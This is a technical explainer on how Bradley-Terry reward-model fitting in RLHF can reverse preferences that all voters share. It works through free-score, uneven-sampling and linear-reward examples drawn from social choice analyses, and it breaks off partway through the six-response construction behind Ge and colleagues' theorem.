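# Whether minimising pairwise ranking losses can violate unanimous preferences

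## Pairwise comparisons, the Bradley-Terry loss and the meaning of unanimity

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which is higher for responses that people prefer. Developers use reward models to train large language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model towards higher scores. To build the reward model, developers collect comparisons, each a record that someone preferred one response to another. They then search for the reward function with the lowest total loss, a penalty for fitting the comparisons poorly.

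The people who supply comparisons often disagree, so a single reward function has to combine their judgments, much as an election combines ballots. A very weak requirement from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, is that if every voter prefers A to B, the combined result should place A above B. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that when the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, the usual way of fitting a reward model can give B the higher reward even though every voter prefers A.

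Such a reversal can be seen as a defect in the training method or as an acceptable trade-off. Ge and colleagues lean towards the first view, describing current RLHF practice as "flawed from an axiomatic viewpoint". The argument for the second is that a limited model cannot match every comparison, and reversing a few pairs may let it fit the rest more closely. Which view is more plausible depends largely on when reversals happen, which in turn depends on the reward model, the loss and the data.

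### From comparisons to a reward model

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, describe the usual pipeline in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model with supervised learning. They then sample pairs of answers to the same prompt from that model, ask human labellers which answer they prefer, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they train the language model using the reward model's scores.

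The reward model is usually a modified language model. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) describe a popular design in which a pretrained encoder turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, and a thin "score head" turns that list into the reward. Two responses with the same list therefore get the same reward.

In the last stage, the optimiser maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a temperature τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution, in which the optimal policy produces each response with its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities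 sum to one. Errors in the reward therefore directly change how likely the policy is to produce each response. If everyone prefers A to B, but B's reward is 0.5 higher and τ is 0.25, the optimal policy multiplies the original odds of B against A by e², or about 7.4.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. A familiar use is estimating the strength of players from the games they win and lose, where each player's ability is fixed and the outcome of a game is partly chance. For two responses with rewards r_a and r_b, the model gives the probability that someone prefers a as

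P(a preferred to b) = e^(r_a) / (e^(r_a) + e^(r_b)) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that one option is preferred to another depends only on the gap between their rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves it unchanged. The probability is one half when the rewards are equal and about 0.88 when the first option's reward is 2 higher.

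The formula also follows from an assumption about noise. In the version Dong and colleagues use, an annotator assigns each response a fixed utility, adds an independent random error to each, and picks the response with the higher total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), their difference follows a logistic distribution, and the probability of picking a is σ of the difference in fixed utilities.

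To get from this model to a loss, developers use maximum likelihood: they look for the rewards under which the labels they observed would have been most probable. If the labels are independent, their joint probability is the product of σ(reward of preferred − reward of other) over all comparisons. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Since −ln σ(t) = ln(1 + e^(−t)), the quantity to minimise is

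total loss = sum over comparisons of ln(1 + e^(−(reward of preferred − reward of other))).

When a labeller prefers a to b, the loss on that comparison is ln 2, about 0.693, if the two rewards are equal. It falls to 0.127 if a's reward is higher by 2, and rises to 2.127 if a's reward is lower by 2. Widening a correct gap from 0 to 2 therefore reduces the loss by 0.57, while a wrong gap of the same size increases it by 1.43. The loss is almost flat when the correct gap is large, but rises by nearly one unit for every unit of reward when the wrong gap is large.

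### Split pairs, unanimous pairs and losses without a minimum

Most of the behaviour that matters later comes from what happens when several people label the same pair. Suppose 70% prefer a and 30% prefer b, and write g for the reward of a minus the reward of b. The average loss per label is

0.7 ln(1 + e^(−g)) + 0.3 ln(1 + e^g).

The slope of this expression is σ(g) − 0.7, which is zero at g = ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The best gap for a split pair is thus the log-odds of the split. Widening the gap further increases the loss, because the loss on the minority's labels grows faster than the loss on the majority's shrinks. When everyone prefers a, the slope is σ(g) − 1, which is negative at every finite gap, so widening the gap always reduces the loss.

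| Gap (reward of a minus reward of b) | Loss per label, all prefer a | Loss per label, 70:30 for a |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 1.527 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.85 | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.727 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.507 |

The loss in the middle column approaches zero as the gap grows but never reaches it. A data set with only this pair therefore has no minimiser, meaning no choice of rewards gives the lowest total loss, and an optimiser left running would push the two rewards apart indefinitely. Disagreement usually prevents this. If pairs with preferences in both directions link all the responses, directly or through other responses, no gap can grow without limit and a minimum exists.

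Some data sets have no loss-minimising reward, and a theory of how loss minimisation ranks alternatives has to cover them too. Ge and colleagues do so by comparing rankings instead of rewards. They assign each ranking the infimum of the losses of the rewards that produce it, which is the lowest value the loss can approach, whether or not any of those rewards attains it. A fitted ranking is any ranking whose infimum equals the infimum over all rewards. A finite set has only finitely many rankings, so at least one always qualifies. In the one-pair example, the ranking with a on top has infimum 0, and the ranking with b on top has infimum 0.693, which it reaches only at a tie. The rule therefore returns a above b, as it should.

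Under this convention, the claim that the fit reverses a pair is quite strong. It means that every reward that orders the pair correctly has a loss at least some fixed amount above what other rewards can reach, so training for longer would not correct the order.

The 70:30 split between a and b could come from a single common taste with a utility gap of 0.85, plus noise, or from a population in which seven people in ten firmly prefer a and the rest firmly prefer b. The loss depends only on the counts, so the fitted gap is the same in both cases. Ge and colleagues note that maximum likelihood belongs to a tradition that treats voters as noisy observers of one underlying truth, and they doubt that it suits people whose values really differ. Collecting more pairwise comparisons does not necessarily help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise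 choices from a mixed group cannot identify the underlying mix of preferences, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses.

### Voters and two requirements on the result

Here, a voter is any source of preferences. Voters are usually annotators or groups of like-minded annotators, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, also treat written principles such as helpfulness as voters. Responses are what voting theorists call candidates. In the basic theory, each voter ranks all the responses, and the collection of rankings is called a profile. Real annotators compare only a few pairs each, but Ge and colleagues point out that assuming complete rankings makes their negative results stronger, since the fit goes wrong even with full information.

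A pair is unanimous if every voter ranks it the same way, and divisive if voters disagree about it. The two requirements that follow concern only the order of the rewards.

Pareto optimality (PO) requires the learned reward to order every unanimous pair as all the voters do. A reversal, in which the reward orders a unanimous pair the opposite way, violates PO. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, write the condition as a strict inequality, so that even a tie on a unanimous pair is a violation. They do this because, if ties counted as agreement, a reward that is zero everywhere would be compatible with every ranking and would pass any test of this kind without carrying any information.

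Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) applies to preference profiles where some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and some reward available to the model produces that ranking. It requires the learned reward to produce exactly that ranking. A unanimous pair is also a majority pair, so PMC implies PO on these profiles.

PMC often imposes no requirement, however, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose voters rank three responses from best to worst, with one third ranking them a, b, c, one third b, c, a, and one third c, a, b. Two thirds then prefer a to b, two thirds b to c, and two thirds c to a, so no set of rewards can match all three majorities. Xiao and colleagues use this example, the Condorcet paradox, to show how group preferences can fall outside the Bradley-Terry model. When every voter has a complete ranking, PO can always be satisfied, because any one voter's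 ranking respects every unanimous preference. This is partly why voting theorists regard PO as a minimal requirement. Every standard voting method meets it in the classical setting.

### What "unanimous" can refer to

The word "unanimous" can describe a population, a sample of voters or a set of labels, and a result about one does not necessarily hold for the others.

Unanimity in the population means that everyone whose preferences the model should reflect prefers a to b. PO gets most of its moral appeal from this sense of unanimity, but nobody observes it directly. It may also be rare. Hollender and Kraiczy remark that agreement on a comparison becomes less likely as the number of raters grows, which is one of their reasons for thinking that PO matters more when there are few voters.

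Unanimity among sampled voters means that everyone whose preferences entered the data agrees. The theorems about reward models mostly use this sense, since they assume a fixed list of voters. But a sample can easily be unanimous when the population is not. If 95% of a population prefers a to b, ten people chosen at random will all prefer a about 60% of the time. Developers also rarely recruit annotators at random from the model's eventual users. *Stanford's Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, warns that pools of annotators differ in their preferences, so the outcome depends on who labels which pairs.

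In the weakest sense, unanimity means that all the labels on a pair agree. Xiao and colleagues define PO this way, over whatever comparisons exist, and state that in practice each comparison usually has at most one labeller. With one label per pair, every labelled pair is unanimous, even if the population is evenly split on it. PO can then be impossible to satisfy. If one annotator prefers a to b, another prefers b to c and a third prefers c to a, all three pairs are unanimous, but no reward can match all three labels. Contradicting one of these labels means going against one person's judgement on one occasion, which is much less serious than going against a preference that everyone shares.

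Noise complicates all three cases. In the model of Dong and colleagues, an annotator who values a above b will still sometimes choose b. A pair on which all underlying preferences agree can therefore appear split in the data, and the fit will treat it that way. The theorems on PO avoid this by assuming that each voter's comparisons match that voter's ranking.

### Linear rewards and difference vectors

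A reward model represents each response a by a list of numbers called its feature vector, x_a. A linear reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, r(a) = θ · x_a, where the vector of weights θ is the same for every response. Training changes θ but not the features.

Many real reward models fit this description or come close to it. If developers freeze the encoder, so that training no longer changes it, and use a linear final layer as the score head, then the encoder's output (the embedding) is a fixed feature vector and training adjusts only the last layer's weights. As Ge and colleagues observe, the result is a linear reward. If training also updates the encoder, the features change during training and results about linear rewards no longer apply directly.

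For a comparison between a and b, the gap in reward is θ · (x_a − x_b), where x_a − x_b is the comparison's difference vector. For example, if x_a = (3, 1), x_b = (1, 2) and θ = (0.5, 0.2), the rewards are 1.7 and 0.9, so the gap is 0.8. The difference vector is (2, −1), and its dot product with θ gives the same gap, 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8.

Hollender and Kraiczy distinguish the roles of a difference vector's direction and its length. Suppose each voter also ranks responses by some private weight vector v, as the linear theory assumes. The voter prefers a to b when v · (x_a − x_b) is positive, which depends only on the direction of the difference vector. Doubling its length doesn't change any voter's preference, but it doubles the gap in reward for a given θ and so changes how much the comparison contributes to the loss. Two comparisons on which the voters hold identical opinions can therefore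 affect θ by different amounts.

Sharing one weight vector also limits which rankings are achievable. Nasipuri and colleagues give the simplest case, in which three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them in one order, a negative weight reverses it, and no weight produces the other four of the six possible rankings. More features allow more rankings, but adding responses shrinks the fraction that is achievable. With ten responses and two features, each of the 45 pairs has a line through the origin on which θ gives both responses equal rewards. These lines divide the plane into at most 90 sectors, each with its own ranking, so at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings are achievable.

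When the voters themselves are linear, this shortage of available rankings cannot by itself explain why the fit reverses a unanimous pair. The reward model could adopt any voter's weight vector, and the resulting ranking would respect every unanimous pair. If minimising the loss still produces a reversal, it has selected a ranking that violates PO even though rankings that satisfy PO were available.

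## A separate score for every response: when unanimity survives

In the simplest setting, there is no shared weight vector, and the reward model can give each response any score. Every ranking is then achievable, so a reversal can only come from the loss or the data. With the Bradley-Terry loss, unanimous pairs always keep their order if every voter compares every pair. They can lose it if developers ask about some pairs more often than others, or ask different people about different pairs.

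### Predicted wins and actual wins

Let n_ab be the number of comparisons that a won against b, let N_ab = n_ab + n_ba be the number of times voters compared the two, and let r_a be the score of a. The pair contributes

n_ab ln(1 + e^(−(r_a − r_b))) + n_ba ln(1 + e^(r_a − r_b))

to the total loss. As r_a rises, this contribution changes at the rate N_ab σ(r_a − r_b) − n_ab, which is the slope calculated earlier for the 70:30 split with counts in place of percentages. At a minimum, the rates for each response must add up to zero, so

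sum over b of N_ab σ(r_a − r_b) = sum over b of n_ab, for every response a.

Under the model, a beats b with probability σ(r_a − r_b), so the left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a. The right side is the number of comparisons a actually won. Because the loss is convex, any scores that satisfy this win-total condition for all responses minimise the loss.

Suppose three voters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, two rank them B, C, A, and all five compare every pair. With A's score fixed at 0, the fit is as follows.

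| Response | Fitted score | Actual wins | Predicted wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | +0.31 | 2 against A, 5 against C, total 7 | 2.88 against A, 4.12 against C, total 7 |
| A | 0 | 3 against B, 3 against C, total 6 | 2.12 against B, 3.88 against C, total 6 |
| C | −1.24 | 2 against A, 0 against B, total 2 | 1.12 against A, 0.88 against B, total 2 |

The fit matches every total but none of the individual pairs. The model underestimates B's wins against C by 0.88 and overestimates B's wins against A by the same amount.

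### Why a unanimous pair keeps its order

Suppose m voters each compare every pair, so that N_ab = m throughout. If a has a higher score than b, the model predicts that a is more likely than b to beat any third response c, because σ increases with the gap in scores. It also predicts that a is more likely than not to beat b. Since every pair has the same number of comparisons, a's predicted win total is larger than b's. At the minimum, predicted totals equal actual totals, so a also won more comparisons than b. Equal scores likewise imply equal totals. The scores therefore rank the responses exactly as their win totals do.

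Suppose every voter prefers a to b. Any voter who prefers b to any other response c must also prefer a to c, so a wins at least as many comparisons against c as b does. Since a also wins all m comparisons against b, its total is at least m higher than b's, and it gets a strictly higher score. This proves that a model with free scores satisfies PO, including the strict version that counts a tie as a violation. In the five-voter example, everyone prefers B to C, and B's total is exactly five higher than C's.

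A response's win total is also its score under the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a response one point for every response ranked below it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this equivalence for hidden context, their term for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the voter's identity. They define a response's Borda count as its average probability of being preferred to the others, and show that the fitted scores rank responses in that order. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward that can take any value on any response. They note that Rajkumar and Agarwal reported similar results in 2014, without considering hidden context.

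The proof above needs a minimum to exist, and the one-pair example showed that unanimity can prevent that. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) gives the exact condition. Suppose each comparison is drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser. A minimiser exists if and only if, within every group of responses linked by comparisons, the arrows lead from any response to any other. If everyone ranks a first, no arrow leads to a, so there is no minimiser. Siththaranjan and colleagues handle this case by adding a small penalty, λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores. The win-total condition then has an extra term λr_a on the left (with λ rescaled to match the counts). This term also increases with the score, so the argument about order still holds.

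### What the Borda ranking does to majorities

The same theorem explains why a fit that respects unanimity can overrule a majority. In the five-voter example, three voters prefer A to B, three prefer A to C, and all five prefer B to C, so the majority ranking is A, B, C. B's unanimous win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A, so the fit puts B first and violates PMC.

Noothigattu and colleagues found a similar failure in pooled data where A beats B by 3 to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2 and B beats C by 10 to 1. The Bradley-Terry scores are 0 for A, about 0.32 for B and about −1.26 for C, which ranks B above A. They also sampled majority percentages uniformly for three responses whose majorities form a consistent ranking, and the Bradley-Terry fit departed from that ranking in 16.6% of the samples. They do not regard this as pathological, because the fit goes against a weak majority in order to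 match a strong preference elsewhere.

Siththaranjan and colleagues are more critical of the Borda count. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about an American grant for low-income students. The fitted reward discourages the chatbot from mentioning the grant, even though reading about it matters far more to the low-income minority than avoiding it does to the majority. Their objection concerns the strength of preferences over a pair on which people disagree, so it does not show a violation of PO.

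### Pareto efficiency for pooled comparisons

The proof for complete rankings applies to few real data sets, because voters usually answer different numbers of questions about different pairs. Noothigattu and colleagues wanted a guarantee for pooled data of this kind. They were motivated partly by a study in which Freedman and colleagues asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers which of two patients should receive a kidney, then fitted a single Bradley-Terry model to all the answers.

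They first consider a simple definition of Pareto efficiency, under which *a* must score at least as high as *b* whenever *a* has beaten *b* and *b* has never beaten *a*. They reject it because, if *a* beats *b* 100 times, *b* beats *c* once and *c* beats *a* once, it forces all three scores to be equal, which ignores the 100 comparisons. The Bradley-Terry fit puts *a* about 4.7 above *b*, with *c* halfway between them, and so contradicts the results of both single comparisons.

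The definition they adopt compares the full records of a and b. It applies if a beat b more often than b beat a and if, for every other response x,

- a beat x more often than b beat x, and
- x beat a less often than x beat b.

Pareto efficiency then requires a's score to be at least as high as b's in every loss-minimising fit.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood always meets this requirement if the probability of winning strictly increases with the gap in scores. This condition holds for the Bradley-Terry model and for the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which assumes normally distributed errors. Their proof supposes that a loss-minimising fit gave b a higher score than a, then swaps the two scores. The swap doesn't affect comparisons between other responses. For each other response x, the model now gives a the higher probability of beating x. Because a has more wins over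 x and fewer losses to it than b does, the labels become more probable. The direct comparisons between a and b also become more probable, because a won most of them. The swapped scores therefore fit the data better than the supposed best fit, which is a contradiction.

Read literally, the definition excludes some unanimous pairs. In the five-voter example, everyone prefers B to C, but B and C each beat A exactly twice, so B's record against A is not strictly better. The swapping proof still works when B and C do equally well against A, because the direct comparison between B and C already makes the improvement strict.

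A more important limitation is that the definition's conditions on the counts can fail even when every voter prefers a to b. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that if each voter values a above b and answers with some random error, the conditions will hold with high probability once there are enough comparisons. That is true if each voter compares a with x as often as b with x. But if voters compare b with x a thousand times and a with x only ten times, b can easily have more wins over x.

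### How uneven questioning reverses a unanimous pair

Suppose group 1 ranks three responses C, A, B from best to worst, and group 2 ranks them A, B, C, so everyone prefers A to B. The developers collect 21 comparisons.

| Pair | Who answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | one voter from either group | A wins 1 |
| A and C | 8 from group 1, 2 from group 2 | A wins 2, C wins 8 |
| B and C | 2 from group 1, 8 from group 2 | B wins 8, C wins 2 |

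A has three wins in total and B has eight. With C's score fixed at 0, the win-total conditions for A and B are

σ(r_A − r_B) + 10σ(r_A) = 3 and σ(r_B − r_A) + 10σ(r_B) = 8.

Adding them gives σ(r_A) + σ(r_B) = 1, because the two direct-comparison terms sum to one, so r_A = −r_B. Writing x for r_B gives σ(−2x) + 10σ(−x) = 3, so x ≈ 0.91. B scores +0.91 and A scores −0.91, so the model gives A only a 14% chance of beating B, even though no voter prefers B to A.

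The reversal is substantial. The total loss at the fitted scores is about 12.38, while the lowest possible loss for scores that put A level with B or above it is 21 ln 2, or about 14.56, reached only when all three scores are equal. If two equally large groups with the same opinions had each compared every pair, the scores would have been about +0.76 for A, 0 for C and −0.76 for B.

This does not contradict the earlier theorem. The win-total condition still holds, but the proof also uses the fact that a voter who prefers B to C must prefer A to C. That is true of every voter here, but it constrains the counts only if the same voters answer both questions. In these data, most of the people who compared A with C prefer C, and most who compared B with C prefer B. The result of Noothigattu and colleagues does not apply either, since it requires A to beat C more often than B does, and here A beats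 C 2 times while B beats C 8 times.

Extra comparisons between A and B would help rank A above B, as the unanimous answers do. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that adding wins for a over b never lowers a's score relative to any other response. In this example, six unanimous answers on A and B produce a tie, and a seventh puts A ahead. Changing the weight of comparisons is one way to use this result.

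Noothigattu and colleagues describe a closely related effect when they merge two data sets. In both sets, a beats c by 6 to 4. In the first, c also beats b by 100 to 1, and in the second, b beats a by 100 to 1. Separate Bradley-Terry fits rank the first set a, c, b and the second b, a, c, so both put a above c. A fit to the merged data instead puts c's score about 3.9 above a's. They call this sensible, because the merged data show a strong consensus for c over b and b over a. If the two sets come from different groups, though, it may be a consensus that neither group shares.

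A reversal can occur even when the voters are representative. Suppose three equally large groups rank the responses, from best to worst, as A, B, D, C; D, C, A, B; and C, A, B, D. All three groups prefer A to B, while two thirds of voters prefer B to D, two thirds D to C and two thirds C to A. If developers ask 30 representative voters about each of the last three pairs, but only one voter about A and B, the fitted scores rank B first, followed by D, C and A at equal intervals, with B about 1.7 above A.

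Some uneven designs are safe for unanimous pairs. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. They show that, with unlimited data, the reward the trained model implies for each response follows a Borda count in which each rival is weighted by how often it appears in the data. In one of their examples, there are two equally common types of user. One type gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. When the third response's share of the sampled responses rises from 2% to 4%, the ranking of the first two, on which the types disagree, flips.

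The users in that example disagree about the first two responses, and sampling can change the order of such a pair. It cannot reverse a unanimous preference, provided the developers draw the two responses in each comparison independently and choose the voter without regard to the pair. If every user type assigns a higher reward to a than to b, then a is more likely than b to beat each rival, so no weighting of the rivals can put b ahead.

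### One label for each pair

Xiao and colleagues formalise the usual practice of one label per comparison by assuming that every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label. The labels may form cycles. They prove that the Bradley-Terry fit then satisfies PMC and Condorcet consistency, which requires that a response that beats every other by majority comes first. Their proof relies on the win-total condition. Since every pair has the same number of labels, the scores rank responses by win total, which is the number of rivals each response beat. If the labels on n responses form a consistent ranking, the totals are n − 1, n − 2 and so on down to 0, in the order of that ranking.

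The proof has a small gap. A response that wins all its comparisons has no finite best score, so the win-total condition has no finite solution in any case the theorem covers. We can fix this by comparing rankings by the lowest loss they can approach. Raising the winner's score without limit drives the loss on all its labels toward zero, leaving only the loss on the other labels. Any ranking that puts a rival above the winner has a loss of at least ln 2 on their comparison, plus the lowest loss the other labels allow.

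Xiao and colleagues offer the theorem as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice despite violating so many axioms. But with one label per pair, the "majority" on a pair is whoever labelled it. If 60% of users prefer a to b, a randomly chosen labeller has a 40% chance of recording the opposite, and PMC will then require the model to follow the minority. The theorem shows only that the fit reproduces consistent labels, which may not reflect what most people want.

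Their data model may also allow more disagreement than a common labelling procedure produces. They cite Ouyang and colleagues, who had labellers rank four to nine responses per prompt. If one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, the labels cannot form a cycle, and a model that can score each response separately will reproduce that person's ranking. Xiao and colleagues reply that they know of no requirement for a labeller's comparisons to form a strict ranking.

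In the main text, they state that the fit violates PO, because three labels that form a cycle lead to three equal scores. In the appendix, however, they write that PO is not well defined for such incomplete data. The two statements are consistent if the first is about unanimous labels and the second is about unanimous people, whose agreement cannot be inferred from such data.

The failure can be worse than a tie, even when every voter has a consistent ranking. Suppose group 1 ranks four responses C, D, A, B and group 2 ranks them A, B, C, D, so that everyone prefers A to B. Each of the six pairs gets one label. A member of group 1 compares A with C and D, and A loses both times, while a member of group 2 compares B with C and D, and B wins both times. The other two pairs are unanimous, so A beats B and C beats D. B and C then have two wins each, while A and D have one. The win-total condition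 gives B a score ln 3, or about 1.10, above A, so the model predicts that B would beat A 75% of the time.

Here the developers cannot tell that the preference for A is unanimous, even though their label correctly favours A and they have asked about every pair equally often. A single label looks the same whether everyone prefers A or only 60% of people do, so fitting to the labels alone gives a unanimous preference no more protection than a 60% majority. Asking several people about the same pair would help distinguish the two cases.

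## A linear reward and two opposed groups: how a unanimous pair is reversed

If every response has its own score and every voter compares every pair, a Bradley-Terry fit keeps all unanimous pairs in order. This guarantee fails when the responses share a weight vector θ. A change in θ that improves the fit on one comparison also changes the reward gaps in the others, so the fit with the lowest total loss may reverse a pair on which everyone agrees. This can happen even with complete data and the same number of comparisons for every pair.

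### One weight and two pairs

Suppose the only feature is an answer's length in hundreds of words, so its reward is θ times its length. Everyone prefers a 300-word answer to a 200-word one. Asked to choose between 300 words and 1,300 words, 70% prefer the shorter answer and 30% the longer one. The features differ by 1 in the unanimous pair and by 10 in the divisive pair. If every voter answers both questions, the average loss per voter is

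ln(1 + e^(−θ)) + 0.7 ln(1 + e^(10θ)) + 0.3 ln(1 + e^(−10θ)).

A positive θ gives longer answers higher rewards and orders the unanimous pair correctly, while a negative θ reverses the order. The slope of the loss is σ(θ) − 1 + 10(σ(10θ) − 0.3), which is zero at the fitted value, θ ≈ −0.061. The fitted model therefore gives the 200-word answer a higher reward than the 300-word answer, although everyone prefers the 300-word answer.

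| | Loss at θ = 0 | Loss at θ = −0.061 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous pair | 0.693 | 0.724 | +0.031 |
| Divisive pair | 0.693 | 0.617 | −0.076 |
| Total | 1.386 | 1.341 | −0.045 |

The divisive pair outweighs the unanimous pair because its difference in features is ten times as large. When θ is zero, the model predicts an even split on both pairs. Lowering θ slightly raises the loss on the unanimous pair at a rate of 0.5 and lowers the loss on the divisive pair at a rate of 10 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 2. If the divisive pair's feature difference has length L and a share p of voters wants a negative θ, the fit reverses the unanimous pair exactly when L(p − 0.5) is greater than 0.5. With a 70:30 split, this happens at any length above 2.5. A single divisive pair of length 1 cannot reverse the unanimous pair, whatever its split, but three such pairs, each split 70:30, can.

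One objection is that the model lacks a necessary feature. The 70% prefer 300 words to both 200 and 1,300, so no single weight on length can describe their preferences. A developer could reasonably respond by adding a feature for excessive length. To show that the problem lies in fitting the loss, an example needs voters whose preferences are linear in the model's features.

### Four responses and two groups of linear voters

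Two features and four responses are enough to reverse a unanimous preference. In the following example, ε is a small positive number, two thirds of the voters have the weight vector (1, 2), and the other third have (−1, 0).

| Response | Features | Value to the two thirds | Value to the one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 4 | −2 |
| b | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c' | (−ε, ε) | ε | ε |

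The larger group ranks the responses a, b, c', c, and the smaller group ranks them c', c, b, a. Both groups prefer c' to c but disagree about every other pair.

As ε shrinks towards zero, the weight vector that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss approaches (0.355, 0.165). The reward of c' minus that of c is ε(θ₂ − θ₁), or about −0.19ε, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two weights. The fit therefore ranks c above c', though every voter prefers c'. It also violates PMC, because the weight vector (1, 2) produces the larger group's ranking, which agrees with the majority on every pair.

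With free scores, the win-total condition holds for each response separately. With shared weights, it becomes

sum over responses of (predicted wins − actual wins) × feature vector = 0.

This gives one equation for each feature instead of one for each response, so errors on different responses can cancel. The table below shows the result for three voters, two from the larger group and one from the smaller, as ε approaches zero. The last column gives the scores from a fit without shared weights, with c fixed at 0.

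| Response | Actual wins | Wins predicted by the linear fit | Linear reward | Free score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 6.0 | 0.88 | 1.51 |
| b | 5 | 5.0 | 0.52 | 1.14 |
| c' | 5 | 3.5 | just below 0 | 1.14 |
| c | 2 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The linear fit predicts 1.5 wins too few for c' and 1.5 too many for c. Since the two responses have almost the same features, these errors cancel almost exactly in the condition above. A linear reward with moderate weights cannot give two nearly identical responses very different rewards, so their comparison has little effect on the weights θ. The comparisons with a and b largely determine θ, which happens to give c a slightly higher reward than c'.

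The pair has more influence on the fit as c' moves away from c, and the fit orders it correctly once c' is far enough away. The threshold distance can be found from the weight vectors with θ₁ = θ₂, which give c and c' equal rewards. Among these, the loss is lowest at about (0.285, 0.285) for every ε. From there, raising θ₂ changes the average loss per voter at the rate 0.0133 − 0.507ε. If this rate is positive, lowering θ₂ reduces the loss, and because the loss is convex, the minimiser must rank c above c'. The fit therefore reverses the unanimous pair when ε is below about 0.026 and orders it correctly above that.

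Within this range, the reversal is very slight. At ε = 0.01 the fitted weights are about (0.329, 0.210), and the reward for c' is only 0.0012 lower than c's. The model predicts that c' would win 49.97% of comparisons with c, when it wins all of them.

### How disagreement limits the size of the weights

If voters agreed about every pair, scaling up their own weight vector would bring the total loss towards zero. A weight vector that reversed any pair would have a loss of at least ln 2 per voter on that pair. The fit would therefore satisfy PO, however small some of the difference vectors were.

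When voters disagree, large weights increase the loss, because a large reward gap on a divisive pair contradicts some voters whichever response it favours. In the four-response example, the gap between a and b is θ₁, and the gap between b and c is θ₁ + θ₂. Voters disagree about both pairs, so neither gap can become large without a large loss, which limits the size of both weights.

Hollender and Kraiczy compare this limit to a finite budget. Their explanation applies whenever the directions of the divisive pairs span the feature space, meaning that any change to θ changes at least one disputed gap. The fit then has a limited amount of weight to divide among the comparisons. Those with long difference vectors, or with directions that appear often in the data, have the most influence on how it is divided.

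They also show that limiting the weights can cause a reversal even when no voters disagree. In a numerical version of their example, a single voter with weight vector (0.1, 1) compares a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01). The voter values them at 0.1, 0 and 0.009, and so ranks them a, c, b. If θ can be any size, the fit reproduces this ranking by scaling up the voter's weights.

Now suppose that θ must have length 1. The voter's weight vector, rescaled to that length, has a total loss of about 1.98. The best vector is about (1.000, 0.004), with a loss of 1.32. It increases the gap between a and each of the other two responses from about 0.1 to about 1, which reduces the loss on two comparisons, but it scores c about 0.01 below b. The loss on that comparison rises by less than 0.01, so the comparison hardly affects which vector is best.

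In the four-response example, the other voters take the place of this explicit limit. As ε approaches zero, the lowest average loss per voter is about 3.903. The best weight vector that gives c and c' equal rewards has a loss of about 3.904, an increase of 0.0013. Respecting the unanimous preference would therefore raise the loss very little. But when ε is tiny, ranking the pair correctly reduces the loss from that pair by even less, because the reward gap between c and c' is only ε times a difference in weights that the other comparisons keep small.

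### The theorem of Ge and colleagues

Ge and colleagues presented the general result as Theorem 3.1 at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. The theorem states that a rule that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss over linear rewards fails both PO and PMC, and that the same is true for a broad class of other convex losses. "Fails" means that some set of responses and voters produces a violation. The theorem does not imply that violations occur in every data set, or give their frequency.

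The proof uses six responses: a, b and c at the same positions as before, and a near-copy of each. The number ε again measures how far the copies are from the originals, and δ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

| Response | Features | Value to the majority, weights (1, 2/δ) | Value to the minority, weights (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 2 + 2/δ | −2 |
| a' | (2 − ε, 1) | 2 + 2/δ − ε | −2 + ε |
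| b | (1, 1) | 1 + 2/δ | −1 |
| b' | (1 − ε, 1) | 1 + 2/δ − ε | −1 + ε |
| c' | (−ε, δε) | ε | ε |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

For ε between 0 and 1, the majority ranks the responses a, a', b, b', c', c, and the minority ranks them c', c, b', b, a', a. Again the two groups agree only that c' is better than c.

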